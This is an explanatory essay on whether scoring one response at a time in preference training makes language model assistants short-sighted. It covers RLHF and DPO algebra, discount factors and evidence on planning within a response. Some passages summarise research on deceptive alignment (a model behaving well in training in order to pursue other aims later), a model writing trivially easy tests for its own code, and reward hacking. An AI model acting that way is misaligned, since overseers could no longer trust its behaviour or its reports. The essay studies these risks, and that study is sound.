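# Does scoring one response at a time make language model assistants short-sighted?

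## Preference training and three meanings of "myopic"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT in 2022, adjusts a language model so that it writes what people prefer to read. In standard RLHF, the model receives a conversation, writes one response and gets a score for it. What the user would have said next plays no part. Whether this makes an assistant short-sighted, or "myopic", about its conversations depends on details of the training and on what "myopic" means, since people use the word for at least three different things.

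### From predicting text to pleasing raters

An assistant begins as a pretrained model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A pretrained model continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an act of Congress and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

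The further training starts with supervised examples: the model learns to imitate conversations in which somebody asks and an assistant answers. Next the developer collects comparisons. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reads a conversation with two candidate responses to its last message and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second network that reads a conversation and a response and puts out a single number. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model gives the numbers their meaning. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

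P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula fits the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a fresh set of conversations, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps it from producing nonsense that scores well. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this training, used roughly 10,000 supervised examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts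 for reinforcement learning.

Some developers leave out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the raters' choices with a simple loss function and no reinforcement learning. This changes little about whether training makes the model short-sighted, because each training example is still a fixed conversation with a better and a worse response. Both RLHF and DPO can be called "single-turn preference training" when each response is scored on its own and later turns don't count toward the score.

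Preference training is only one part of how a current assistant is trained. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the result of many rounds of training. Preference tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to define, and a growing share of the computing goes to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning developed around problems in which an action now changes the situation later. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. Switching the heater on in a very cold room earns nothing until the room has warmed up. A rule that counted only immediate points would rank heating the room and leaving it cold as equally good.

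A conversation has the same structure. A turn is one user message and the assistant's response to it. In turn t, x_t is the conversation up to and including the user's message, y_t is everything the model writes before control returns to the user, including hidden reasoning, and r_t is the score of that response. The user's next message is added to x_t and y_t to form x_{t+1}. The policy, which training changes, is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response given x_t.

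What training should aim at depends on how much later scores count. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definition of the return, which for a conversation from turn t onwards reads

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies later rewards once for each further turn. If γ is 1, the reward from every turn counts in full, and if it is 0, only r_t counts.

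The discount factor γ can determine which response scores higher. In an invented example, a user's spreadsheet formula keeps failing. The assistant could guess at a fix, which reads well and scores 8, but the guess is wrong and the next two turns, spent correcting it, score 3 each. Or it could ask what the column contains, a duller response that scores 5, after which two smooth turns score 9 each. The guess wins by 8 to 5 when γ is 0, but the question wins by 23 to 14 when γ is 1. The question scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.37, so even a modest weight on later turns favours asking.

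An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward for one update. If the episode is a whole conversation, smooth later turns can add to the reward for the question that led to them. In single-turn preference training, the episode is one response. This makes it a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the learner sees a context, acts once, gets a score and has no influence on the next context. Measured in turns, the discount factor (γ) is effectively 0. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, likewise equates optimising for the next reward alone with a discount factor of 0 or a horizon of one step.

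Lambert's textbook gives the usual discount factor (γ) for RLHF as 1, which could mislead readers who go on to the technical literature. This γ applies across the tokens within a response, so it is compatible with a γ of 0 across turns.

### Objective, behaviour, goals

Training has a *myopic objective* when nothing that happens in later turns affects the score a response earns. A call centre's pay scheme is myopic in this sense if it rewards staff by the rating each caller leaves at the end of a call and ignores whether the caller had to ring again the next day. Staff paid this way may or may not be short-sighted themselves.

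An assistant shows *myopic behaviour* when it acts as if later turns did not matter. For example, a user travelling with a toddler asks for a ten-day itinerary in Japan. The assistant writes out all ten days without asking about the budget or whether any children are coming, and the user spends the next four turns correcting the plan. An observer can identify this behaviour from transcripts without knowing how the assistant was trained.

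*Myopic goals* are harder to observe. An assistant has them if, when choosing what to do, it does not care about later turns for their own sake. A temp on the last day of a contract may similarly not care how things go at the office the next day.

The temp, whose goals are short-sighted, may still behave far-sightedly by writing careful handover notes, because the supervisor reads them before signing the timesheet. Conversely, a call-centre worker who likes people may spend an extra five minutes to save the caller a second call, although the scheme pays nothing for it. An assistant that puts weight on how the conversation goes can also behave short-sightedly because it is bad at predicting what will happen later in the conversation.

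### Looking ahead for the sake of the present

Writers on AI safety have drawn related distinctions, mostly about other kinds of training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 essay about pretraining, distinguishes cognitive myopia (not considering the future at all), value myopia (placing no value on future states or rewards), and consequence-blindness (choosing without regard to how the choice affects the future).

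The essay's chess example shows that a model can consider the future while valuing only the present, which is why the first two meanings must be kept separate. A model predicts a strong player's next move better if it works out how the opponent would reply several moves on, even when only the accuracy of the current prediction counts. Similarly, if raters like responses that anticipate the user's next problem, an assistant whose only aim was a high rating for its current response would have good reason to think about that problem.

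According to the essay, pretraining is not value-myopic either. In a transformer, the network behind most language models, the computation at each token can draw on the computation at earlier ones, so training shapes the earlier computation partly to help predict later tokens. A model processing "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving the tower's location, though the next word is almost certainly "is". The essay also reports an informal experiment with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in which preventing training from shaping earlier computation this way did little harm to the smallest model and more as size increased. It gives no figures, so the experiment is weak evidence at best.

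But pretraining is consequence-blind, because the text already exists and no prediction can alter what comes next. A comment under the essay illustrates this. A model must give the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then a weaker component must give the eleventh. The model could answer 55.0000000000034, including the ninth number, 34, so that the weaker component only has to add the two. Training will not produce this trick, because the extra digits make the first answer less accurate, and during training the second component reads the correct first answer from the data, so it never sees them.

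Single-turn preference training doesn't fit neatly under any of these terms. Within a response, it is not consequence-blind, because the model writes the whole text and the score depends on where its early sentences lead. Between turns, it resembles the Fibonacci case. The next conversation comes from the dataset, so anything in this response that would have helped later has no chance to do so.

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* distinguishes per-step from per-episode myopia. It proposes training one model to predict what a person will come to believe while a second model tries to shift that prediction. If the second model is rewarded for every shift and plans across steps, it will release information in small pieces to earn more reward in total. If it is myopic per step, it will immediately reveal everything that pushes the prediction its way. A model that is myopic only per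 episode may plan freely within the episode but does not plan for anything after it. *IID vs Myopia* adds that training in separate episodes is not itself myopia, though it removes any benefit from strategies that span several episodes. When each response is a separate episode and a step means a turn, the two kinds of myopia coincide. When training runs over whole conversations, they differ, because a model that is myopic only per episode can plan across turns.

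Joe Carlsmith warns in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the period over which training actually puts pressure on a model may differ from what people naturally call an episode. For a chatbot, the natural episode is a single response, but if the scores carry information about later turns, that period extends beyond the response.

### Who wants a short-sighted assistant

Tutoring, debugging and planning all depend on early turns whose benefits come later. An assistant that aims for the best immediate rating will do these tasks poorly because it will guess when it should ask the user a question.

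Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, have hoped for short-sighted models. Their main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it will be deployed and can then pursue other aims. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that earns an agent 1 point in the present episode but loses it 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button accepts less now to get more later, as a deceptive model does. An agent that puts no weight on the future should press it every time.

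The same essay gives reasons to doubt this hope. If successive copies of an agent reason alike, one that refrains can infer that its predecessor refrained too, so it gets 0 points instead of the −9 it would get if every agent pressed. In another case, the 10-point penalty falls on every agent after the thousandth step. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of those agents then does better by refraining, even if it counts only its own present reward. Myopia also doesn't determine what the goal is, and an agent could myopically hold the goal "do not press the button". The essay also states that myopic training is not sufficient for myopic thinking.

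Farquhar and colleagues want something more modest, a training method that gives a model no incentive to use one step to set up a trick that increases its reward in a later step. Their example is a model that writes trivially easy tests for its own code and then passes them. They accept that a model trained this way will also miss good strategies that its overseers cannot understand, and they do not recommend the method for current systems.

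### The argument

The case for thinking that ordinary assistants are short-sighted has three premises:

1. Single-turn preference training scores each response alone.
2. So training gives no credit for a response's effects on later turns.
3. So the assistant learns to ignore those effects.

Some people who train models accept the conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) treats it as known that policies trained this way favour the immediate turn at the expense of the whole conversation, and cites two earlier papers in support. *Non-myopia stories* gives the intuition behind the third premise by asking, rhetorically, why a model would care about what happens after an episode if it gets no reward for it.

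Both uses of "so" need defending. The first moves from how many responses a score covers to what information the score contains, but a rater who looks at a single response may still be judging where it will lead. The second moves from the objective to behaviour, or, on a stronger reading, to goals. Training that doesn't reward looking ahead doesn't necessarily penalize it. A model that learned the habit from pretraining text or supervised examples could keep it, at least where asking the useful question doesn't lower the immediate score, as it does by three points in the spreadsheet example.

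## How scoring one response at a time leaves out later turns

The argument is that because training scores each response alone, it gives no credit for later effects. We can settle most of this step with algebra by comparing the single-turn and whole-conversation versions of the update rule, the formula that turns scores into changes in the model's parameters. The comparison shows which terms are missing from the single-turn version.

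### The update for a whole conversation

Lambert starts from the probability of everything that happens in an episode. For a conversation, this is the probability of the user's opening message, multiplied at every turn by the probability of the model's response and the probability of what the user sends next. With π for the policy and p for the user's behaviour,

P(conversation) = p(x_1) · π(y_1 | x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1, y_1) · π(y_2 | x_2) · p(x_3 | x_2, y_2) · …

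Training should raise the expected return, and it can only change the π factors. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating the sum with respect to the model's parameters removes every factor that belongs to the user, because users' habits don't depend on those parameters. One term per turn survives, ∇ log π(y_t | x_t), which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response y_t more likely after history x_t. The scores determine how far to move, and whether to move that way or the opposite way. Scores from before turn t drop out on average, because y_t came too late to affect them. This leaves

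update from turn t ∝ ∇ log π(y_t | x_t) × (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …)

The bracket is the return G_t. (Strictly, a return measured from the start of the conversation would also shrink turn t's whole update by γ^(t−1). The formula omits that factor, as implementations commonly do, so that every turn counts as the present when its own response is up for an update.)

The user's behaviour no longer appears in the derivative, but it still affects the scores in the bracket, because r_{t+1} scores the response the model wrote after the user's reply. The developer therefore needs no theory of how users react. If clarifying questions tend to lead to better second turns, the bracket will contain larger scores when y_t is a clarifying question, and training will make such questions more common. All of this influence passes through the next history, x_{t+1}, which contains both y_t and the user's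 reply to it.

### What single-turn training keeps

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, print the discounted objective beside the simplification that many RLHF methods use. The simplified version treats prompts as independent of one another and maximises the expected value of r(x, y). Its update is

update ∝ ∇ log π(y | x) × r(x, y), with x drawn from a fixed dataset

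The multiplier is now only the present score instead of the whole return, and the history x no longer comes from a conversation the model has been having. A developer could make either change without the other. The model could hold complete conversations while training credited each response with only its own score, or it could continue a stored conversation from the middle with a simulated user and receive credit for everything that followed.

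With both changes, x_{t+1} does not appear in the update, because the next history comes from the dataset regardless of what the model has just written.

The usual refinements still leave out x_{t+1}. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, has the model write several responses to the same history and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* used groups of 16 responses. Training made responses more likely if they scored above their group's average and less likely if they scored below it. That average covers only responses to the same history and nothing that comes after them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, uses an extra network to predict how an unfinished response will score, but in this setting the prediction also covers nothing after the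 response ends.

The simplification made sense in its original setting, where few requests were conversations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, describes a "bandit environment" that "presents a random customer prompt and expects a response to the prompt", then gives the reward model's score and ends the episode. The researchers ran 256,000 such episodes, roughly eight for each prompt. Of the prompts used for comparisons, 45.6% asked for a piece of text and only 8.4% were chat. The researchers also discarded prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, so no prompt could include a long conversation.

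Later that year, OpenAI announced ChatGPT. In the announcement, which Lambert quotes, OpenAI said it had trained the model using the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Methods designed for one-off requests were now being used for a conversational product. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, call treating multi-turn dialogue as a bandit problem "an unexplained decision", since reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over a whole task.

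They count Anthropic's early assistant among the examples. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call each response a timestep and a full conversation a trajectory. But in their procedure, the model writes one response to each prompt and receives a reward at the end of that response. A language model that was given about ten human queries and produced similar ones generated 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts.

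In October 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* still described training on one user-facing reply at a time as typical.

### The same gap in DPO

DPO has no reinforcement learning and so no return to cut short, but its formula has the same gap. With x for the history, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the loss as

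loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model, π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets how strongly training holds the new model to the old one. Differentiating gives

update ∝ w × ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) )

The weight w is large when the model currently favours the wrong response. Both gradients have the same x, and neither includes any later history. The data for the paper's dialogue experiments could not have supplied any, because each of the 170,000 conversations, collected by Anthropic, ends in two candidate responses and a label for the better one. DPO in this form is further from live conversation than RLHF, because the model being trained writes nothing during training and learns from two responses that another model wrote.

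A theorem in the paper shows that adding an amount f(x) to every score, where f depends on the history and not on the response, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. For instance, let f add 5 points whenever the user's latest message contains a thank-you. In single-turn training, both candidate responses to that message receive the 5 points, so the bonus cancels. In training on whole conversations, the bonus would matter a great deal, because the response before the thank-you would receive γ × 5 for eliciting it. Single-turn training therefore ignores how good a position the conversation has reached, which an assistant needs to know in order to plan ahead.

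This also means that a developer can't fix the problem by taking a reward model fitted to single responses, adding up its scores over the turns of a conversation and setting γ to 1. Comparisons between responses to the same history give no information about f, so the scores may contain arbitrary amounts of it, which would no longer cancel when the scores are added up. Knox and colleagues also point out that when each compared segment is one response long, the reward model is the same whatever value of γ the developer has in mind, even though γ can change which policy is best.

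### Histories that somebody else wrote

Much preference data contains conversations of several turns, which have to be converted for single-turn algorithms. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual conversion. Given a conversation of H turns, the developer treats everything before the final response, y_H, as one long prompt and optimises only that response.

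Suppose a stored conversation is about a boiler that keeps switching itself off. In turn 1 the assistant asked for the pressure gauge reading, and in turn 4 it explained how to refill the system. After the conversion, training scores only the explanation. The model still reads the question about the gauge, but no score makes that question more or less likely, even though the assistant could not have given the explanation without it. The developer could also cut the conversation after turn 1 and train on the question as a final response. The question would then get a score, but the score would not account for the explanation that the user's answer made possible.

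As a side effect of the conversion, the model trains on histories whose earlier responses came from some other model or person, but when people use the assistant, it wrote those responses itself. Gao and colleagues call this difference covariate shift, the statistical term for a change in a model's inputs between training and use. The inputs needn't differ at turn 1, because the model hasn't written anything yet. From turn 2 onwards, the input includes the model's own responses, and the gap grows if an odd response at turn 2 makes an odder one at turn 3 more likely.

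In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the share of a counselling model's replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% during single-turn training. One such reply does no harm, but five in a row make the conversation worse for the patient. The reward model scored each reply against a history from the dataset, which didn't include the counselling model's own earlier replies, so the score couldn't reflect this repetition. The researchers then had the model continue its own conversations with a simulated patient for up to four replies, so that the reward model's input included any repetition. The model still exploited the reward model's weaknesses, and several of the same bad habits reappeared, such as asking stacked questions.

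*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained by single-turn reinforcement learning on reasoning problems tended to repeat themselves when a user rejected an answer and asked for another attempt. After training with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, the share of what the paper calls effective answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters. The mismatch in histories could explain this, since single-turn training never includes a model's own failed answer followed by a request to try again. The repetition could also come from a narrower range of outputs. Bai and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of things a model will write, which would make it repeat itself more often whatever histories it was trained on.

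Developers can reduce the mismatch without giving credit for later turns. Bai and colleagues still scored one response at a time, but they repeatedly had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest models and trained again with the new comparisons, so that the conversation histories came from models closer to the current one. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the model whose training data included these newer comparisons. The newer histories may have contributed, but the responses being compared had also improved, so the test can't separate the two effects.

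Readers of transcripts can easily confuse a mismatch in histories with short-sightedness. If an assistant does badly in turn 5, it may have made a mistake in turn 2 that caused the trouble, and credit for later turns would discourage that kind of mistake. Or turn 2 may have been fine, and the assistant may be bad at continuing conversations that contain its own writing. One test is to give it the same conversation with its earlier responses rewritten by somebody else. If turn 5 improves even though the user has supplied no extra information, the history was at least part of the problem.

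### Is the discount factor 0 or 1?

Two papers give different values for the discount factor in RLHF, and both are right because they count different units. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, count tokens, as Lambert's textbook does, and state that RLHF sets the discount factor to 1. Knox and colleagues count turns and state that the bandit treatment is equivalent to setting it to 0.

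| What counts as a step | When the reward model's score arrives | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| One token within a response | After the last token | 1 |
| One response within a conversation | After every response | 0 |

A discount factor of 1 makes sense within a response because every token then receives the full score. With a factor of 0.99 per token, the first word of a 500-token response would receive less than 1% of the final score, so training would do little to improve how responses begin. Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount within the response.

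But no discount factor can include rewards that come after the episode ends. Lambert and Calandra add that the model takes no further actions for the given prompt, which is why they too call the problem a contextual bandit. A factor of 1 in an episode that stops after one response gives the same update, ∇ log π(y_t | x_t) × r_t, as a factor of 0 in an episode that continues. Some authors avoid the ambiguity by stating the horizon, the number of turns in an episode. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) defines the single-turn setting as a horizon of 1.

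The γ in the InstructGPT paper's training objective sets how much ordinary pretraining text the researchers mixed in to stop the model from losing other abilities. Readers could mistake it for a discount factor, but its value, 27.8, is too large for one.

### Guess or ask

The spreadsheet example showed that which response has the higher return can depend on γ. A second invented example shows how much this can change the trained model's behavior. A user pastes in a customer list and asks the assistant to remove the duplicates. Some customers share an email address but have different names, and the user hasn't said whether they count as duplicates. If the assistant guesses, its response scores 0.6, and the next turn, which may involve fixing a wrong guess, scores 0.5 on average. If it asks, the question scores 0.3 and the next turn scores 1.0. Later turns make no difference in this example.

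The returns are 0.6 + 0.5γ for guessing and 0.3 + 1.0γ for asking, so asking wins once γ exceeds 0.6.

The DPO paper also gives a formula for where training would end up if it worked perfectly. In the best policy, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by e^(score/β). For two possible responses this means

odds of asking after training = odds before × e^((score of asking − score of guessing)/β)

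Suppose that the model asked half the time before training and that β is 0.1. If each response's score were its return over both turns, the outcome would depend on γ as follows.

| γ | Return from guessing | Return from asking | How often the trained model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 88% |

Single-turn preference training corresponds to the top row. It nearly eliminates the clarifying question, although asking produces the better conversation by 1.3 to 1.1.

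The cause is the gap of 0.3 between the two present scores. If the question had also scored 0.6, the exponent would have been 0, and the model would have kept asking half the time, although the excellent second turn would still have added nothing to the question's score. A far-sighted habit from earlier training can therefore survive if it doesn't lower the present score. If it does lower the score, training makes the habit less common, and the effect is stronger when β is smaller.

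This calculation treats each conversation separately, but in real training all conversations share the same parameters. If questions lose points in one kind of conversation, the model may also start asking fewer of them in conversations where they would lose no points. The formula does not estimate the size of this spillover.

### Everything depends on the score

The example also assumed that a rater would give the question only 0.3. If the rater gave it 0.7, the result would reverse. The odds of asking would rise by a factor of e, and the model would ask 73% of the time, with γ still at 0. The effect of single-turn training on clarifying questions therefore depends on how raters judge them.

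Real raters have had mixed instructions about asking clarifying questions. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues listed asking for clarification among the helpful behaviours when an instruction is too confusing. For the training tasks, they told raters to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. Raters may therefore never have compared responses to some of the requests where a question would have been most useful. Lang and colleagues doubt that instructions could fully solve the problem, because they think a rater can hardly tell whether answering or asking is better without seeing how the user replies and what the assistant does with the reply.

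A developer can also include an estimate of the value of later turns in the score. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, replace the usual reward model with one that estimates Q(x, y), the expected return if the model gives response y now and then continues to respond as it currently does. They fit this estimate to logged conversations with known outcomes. The training algorithm is still ordinary single-turn GRPO, in which each episode is one response. In the list example with γ at 1, asking would now score 1.3 and guessing 1.1, so single-turn training would favour asking.

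They prove that this improves whole conversations. Suppose that in every possible history, the new policy's responses have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's. Then using the new policy for the first turn and the old one afterwards does no worse than using the old one throughout, because that is what Q measures. By the same reasoning, also switching the second turn to the new policy does no harm, and so on to the end of the conversation.

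The proof requires its condition to hold in every possible history. A Q estimated from logs is reliable only for histories and responses like those in the logs, and the new policy may produce different ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore alternate between training and deployment, collecting new conversations with each new policy before estimating Q again.

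## Long horizons inside a single response

The contextual bandit treats a response as one action, but that action can be thousands of tokens long. A 5,000-token program contains as much text as 25 exchanges of 200 tokens each, and a function the model defines near the top has to suit the code that calls it near the bottom. A model that could not look ahead at all would be bad at this, so single-turn training does reward looking ahead within a response.

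### One score for every token

Writing a response can itself be treated as a decision process. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus every token so far, and an action as the choice of the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The process stops at a marker that ends the response, and no reward comes after it. The next state within a response depends only on what the model writes, unlike between turns, when it depends on what the user types.

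The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the single-turn update splits into one piece per token:

update ∝ [ ∇ log π(token 1 | x) + ∇ log π(token 2 | x, token 1) + … ] × r(x, y)

Training weights every piece of a response, including the first word, by the score the whole response earned. This is a blunt way to assign credit, because when a good opening precedes a disastrous ending, training makes both less likely. It works because the model writes many responses, and openings that tend to lead to good continuations get higher scores on average.

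PPO's extra network, which predicts how an unfinished response will score, makes the credit more precise. Suppose it initially predicts a 5 for an answer about a tenancy dispute. After a clear first sentence, the prediction rises to 6.2, but the response then contradicts itself and scores a 4. In the simplest version of the method, the first sentence gets a credit of +1.2 and the contradiction gets −2.2, even though the reward model scored only the finished response.

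The penalty for moving away from the starting model applies to each token as the model writes it, while the reward model's score arrives after the last token of the response. An unusual opening therefore incurs a penalty immediately, but training still favours it if it raises the final score by more than that penalty.

### Reading a DPO-trained model as a value function

DPO looks even more like a bandit method, because it only ever compares complete responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also has a token-level reading. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total reward to expect after adding token a to text s and continuing as well as possible, and let V\*(s) be the value of the text before that choice. Both include the penalty for departing from the starting model. The best policy is then

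π\*(a | s) = e^((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / β)

A language model already computes its probabilities in this form. It produces a number called a logit for each possible next token, exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to 1. We can therefore treat the logits as Q-values. Under mild assumptions, every language model is the best policy for some token-level reward. This is true even of a model with random parameters, so it can't be evidence of planning.

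The raters' comparisons are what tie the reward to something people want. Rearranging the formulas gives, for each token,

β log [π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

where s′ is the text with the new token added. If the only reward comes at the end, r is 0 for all earlier tokens, and the right-hand side is the amount by which the token improved or damaged the response's prospects. Say a cover letter has a value of 0.5 before the greeting and 0.2 after a greeting that names the wrong company. With β at 0.1, ideal training would cut the probability of that greeting to e^(−3), or about 5%, of what it was. No rater needs to have pointed at the greeting.

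If we add these quantities up over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V\*(s_0), the value of the prompt. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so V\*(s_0) cancels too, as the thank-you bonus did, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. So DPO can in principle learn the value of every position in a response relative to the start, but not the value of the start itself.

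The result assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to total reward, and that training finds the best policy. Real training has limited data, so it may not find that policy. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that a preference model for whole responses does not model preferences between partial ones, and that DPO stays within the bandit setting regardless of what the theory permits. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a different loss, starting from rewards for individual tokens.

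Rafailov and colleagues also used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post by someone who had been offered a job at $38,000, and changed the salary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The model's implied reward for each token changed at both errors and barely changed elsewhere, even though its training had compared only whole summaries. This is one illustrative example, and the researchers call for larger studies.

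A second test used beam search, which keeps several partial texts going at once and continues the most probable ones. With five beams, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than with one beam, according to GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and worse.

### Do models prepare for later tokens?

Crediting early tokens with later results gives models an incentive to prepare for later tokens, but experiments are needed to tell whether they do. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reported informally that preventing such preparation hurts larger models more than smaller ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* and published numbers.

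"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests two explanations for why a model's internal state at one token often contains information about later tokens. The model might compute something that is useless now because it will help later, which the paper calls pre-caching. Or the computation that helps now might also happen to help later, which the paper calls breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, the researchers trained some models "myopically", so that errors on later tokens could not adjust the computation at earlier ones. This training can still produce breadcrumbs, but it does not reward pre-caching.

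In their artificial task, a model reads random numbers. At each position it must return either the current number or a sum of ten sines, each calculated from one of the ten preceding numbers. Calculating each sine as its number arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but it saves the model from calculating ten at once later. Ordinary training led the model to do this even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time. When the sum was always needed, the ordinary model's error was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero.

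The difference was much smaller on real text. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a prediction loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A version that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33, so breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of context. The gap widened with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But those runs started from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so some of the gap may come from undoing that training. All the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

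Rhyming poems offer a more direct test, because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of parts of its network out of 30 million "features", many of which are active for a recognisable concept such as a particular word. They used the copy to trace which features led to which outputs, then checked the results by changing the original model's internal activity.

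Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun, so the model did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. Injecting a feature for "green" also changed the ending, but only when they injected it at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time.

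The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also estimate that the tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The poems show that a deployed assistant can plan a line ahead, but not how often it does.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a much simpler technique on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added the difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued a line about a bird's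 wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight" rhymes, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check that the middle of a line prepares for its ending, they deleted the first line and the final word, then asked each model to supply the final word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

Maar and colleagues' most relevant evidence on preference training is their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions generally had higher planning scores, and Maar and colleagues suggest that ordinary post-training may strengthen planning. But the tuned models also rhymed better, so the higher scores could partly reflect greater skill at the task. The comparison provides no evidence that post-training removes the ability to plan within a response.

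### How far ahead?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write both that word and a context that fits it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires the representation to affect the words leading up to the planned one. Reading a future word out of a model's internal state isn't enough to show planning. A model can continue the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning, even though an observer may be able to predict the next several numbers from its internal state.

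Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. Making them five times stronger corrected many failures, including in medium-sized models that usually got "an" wrong.

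The evidence for planning was weaker in couplets. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

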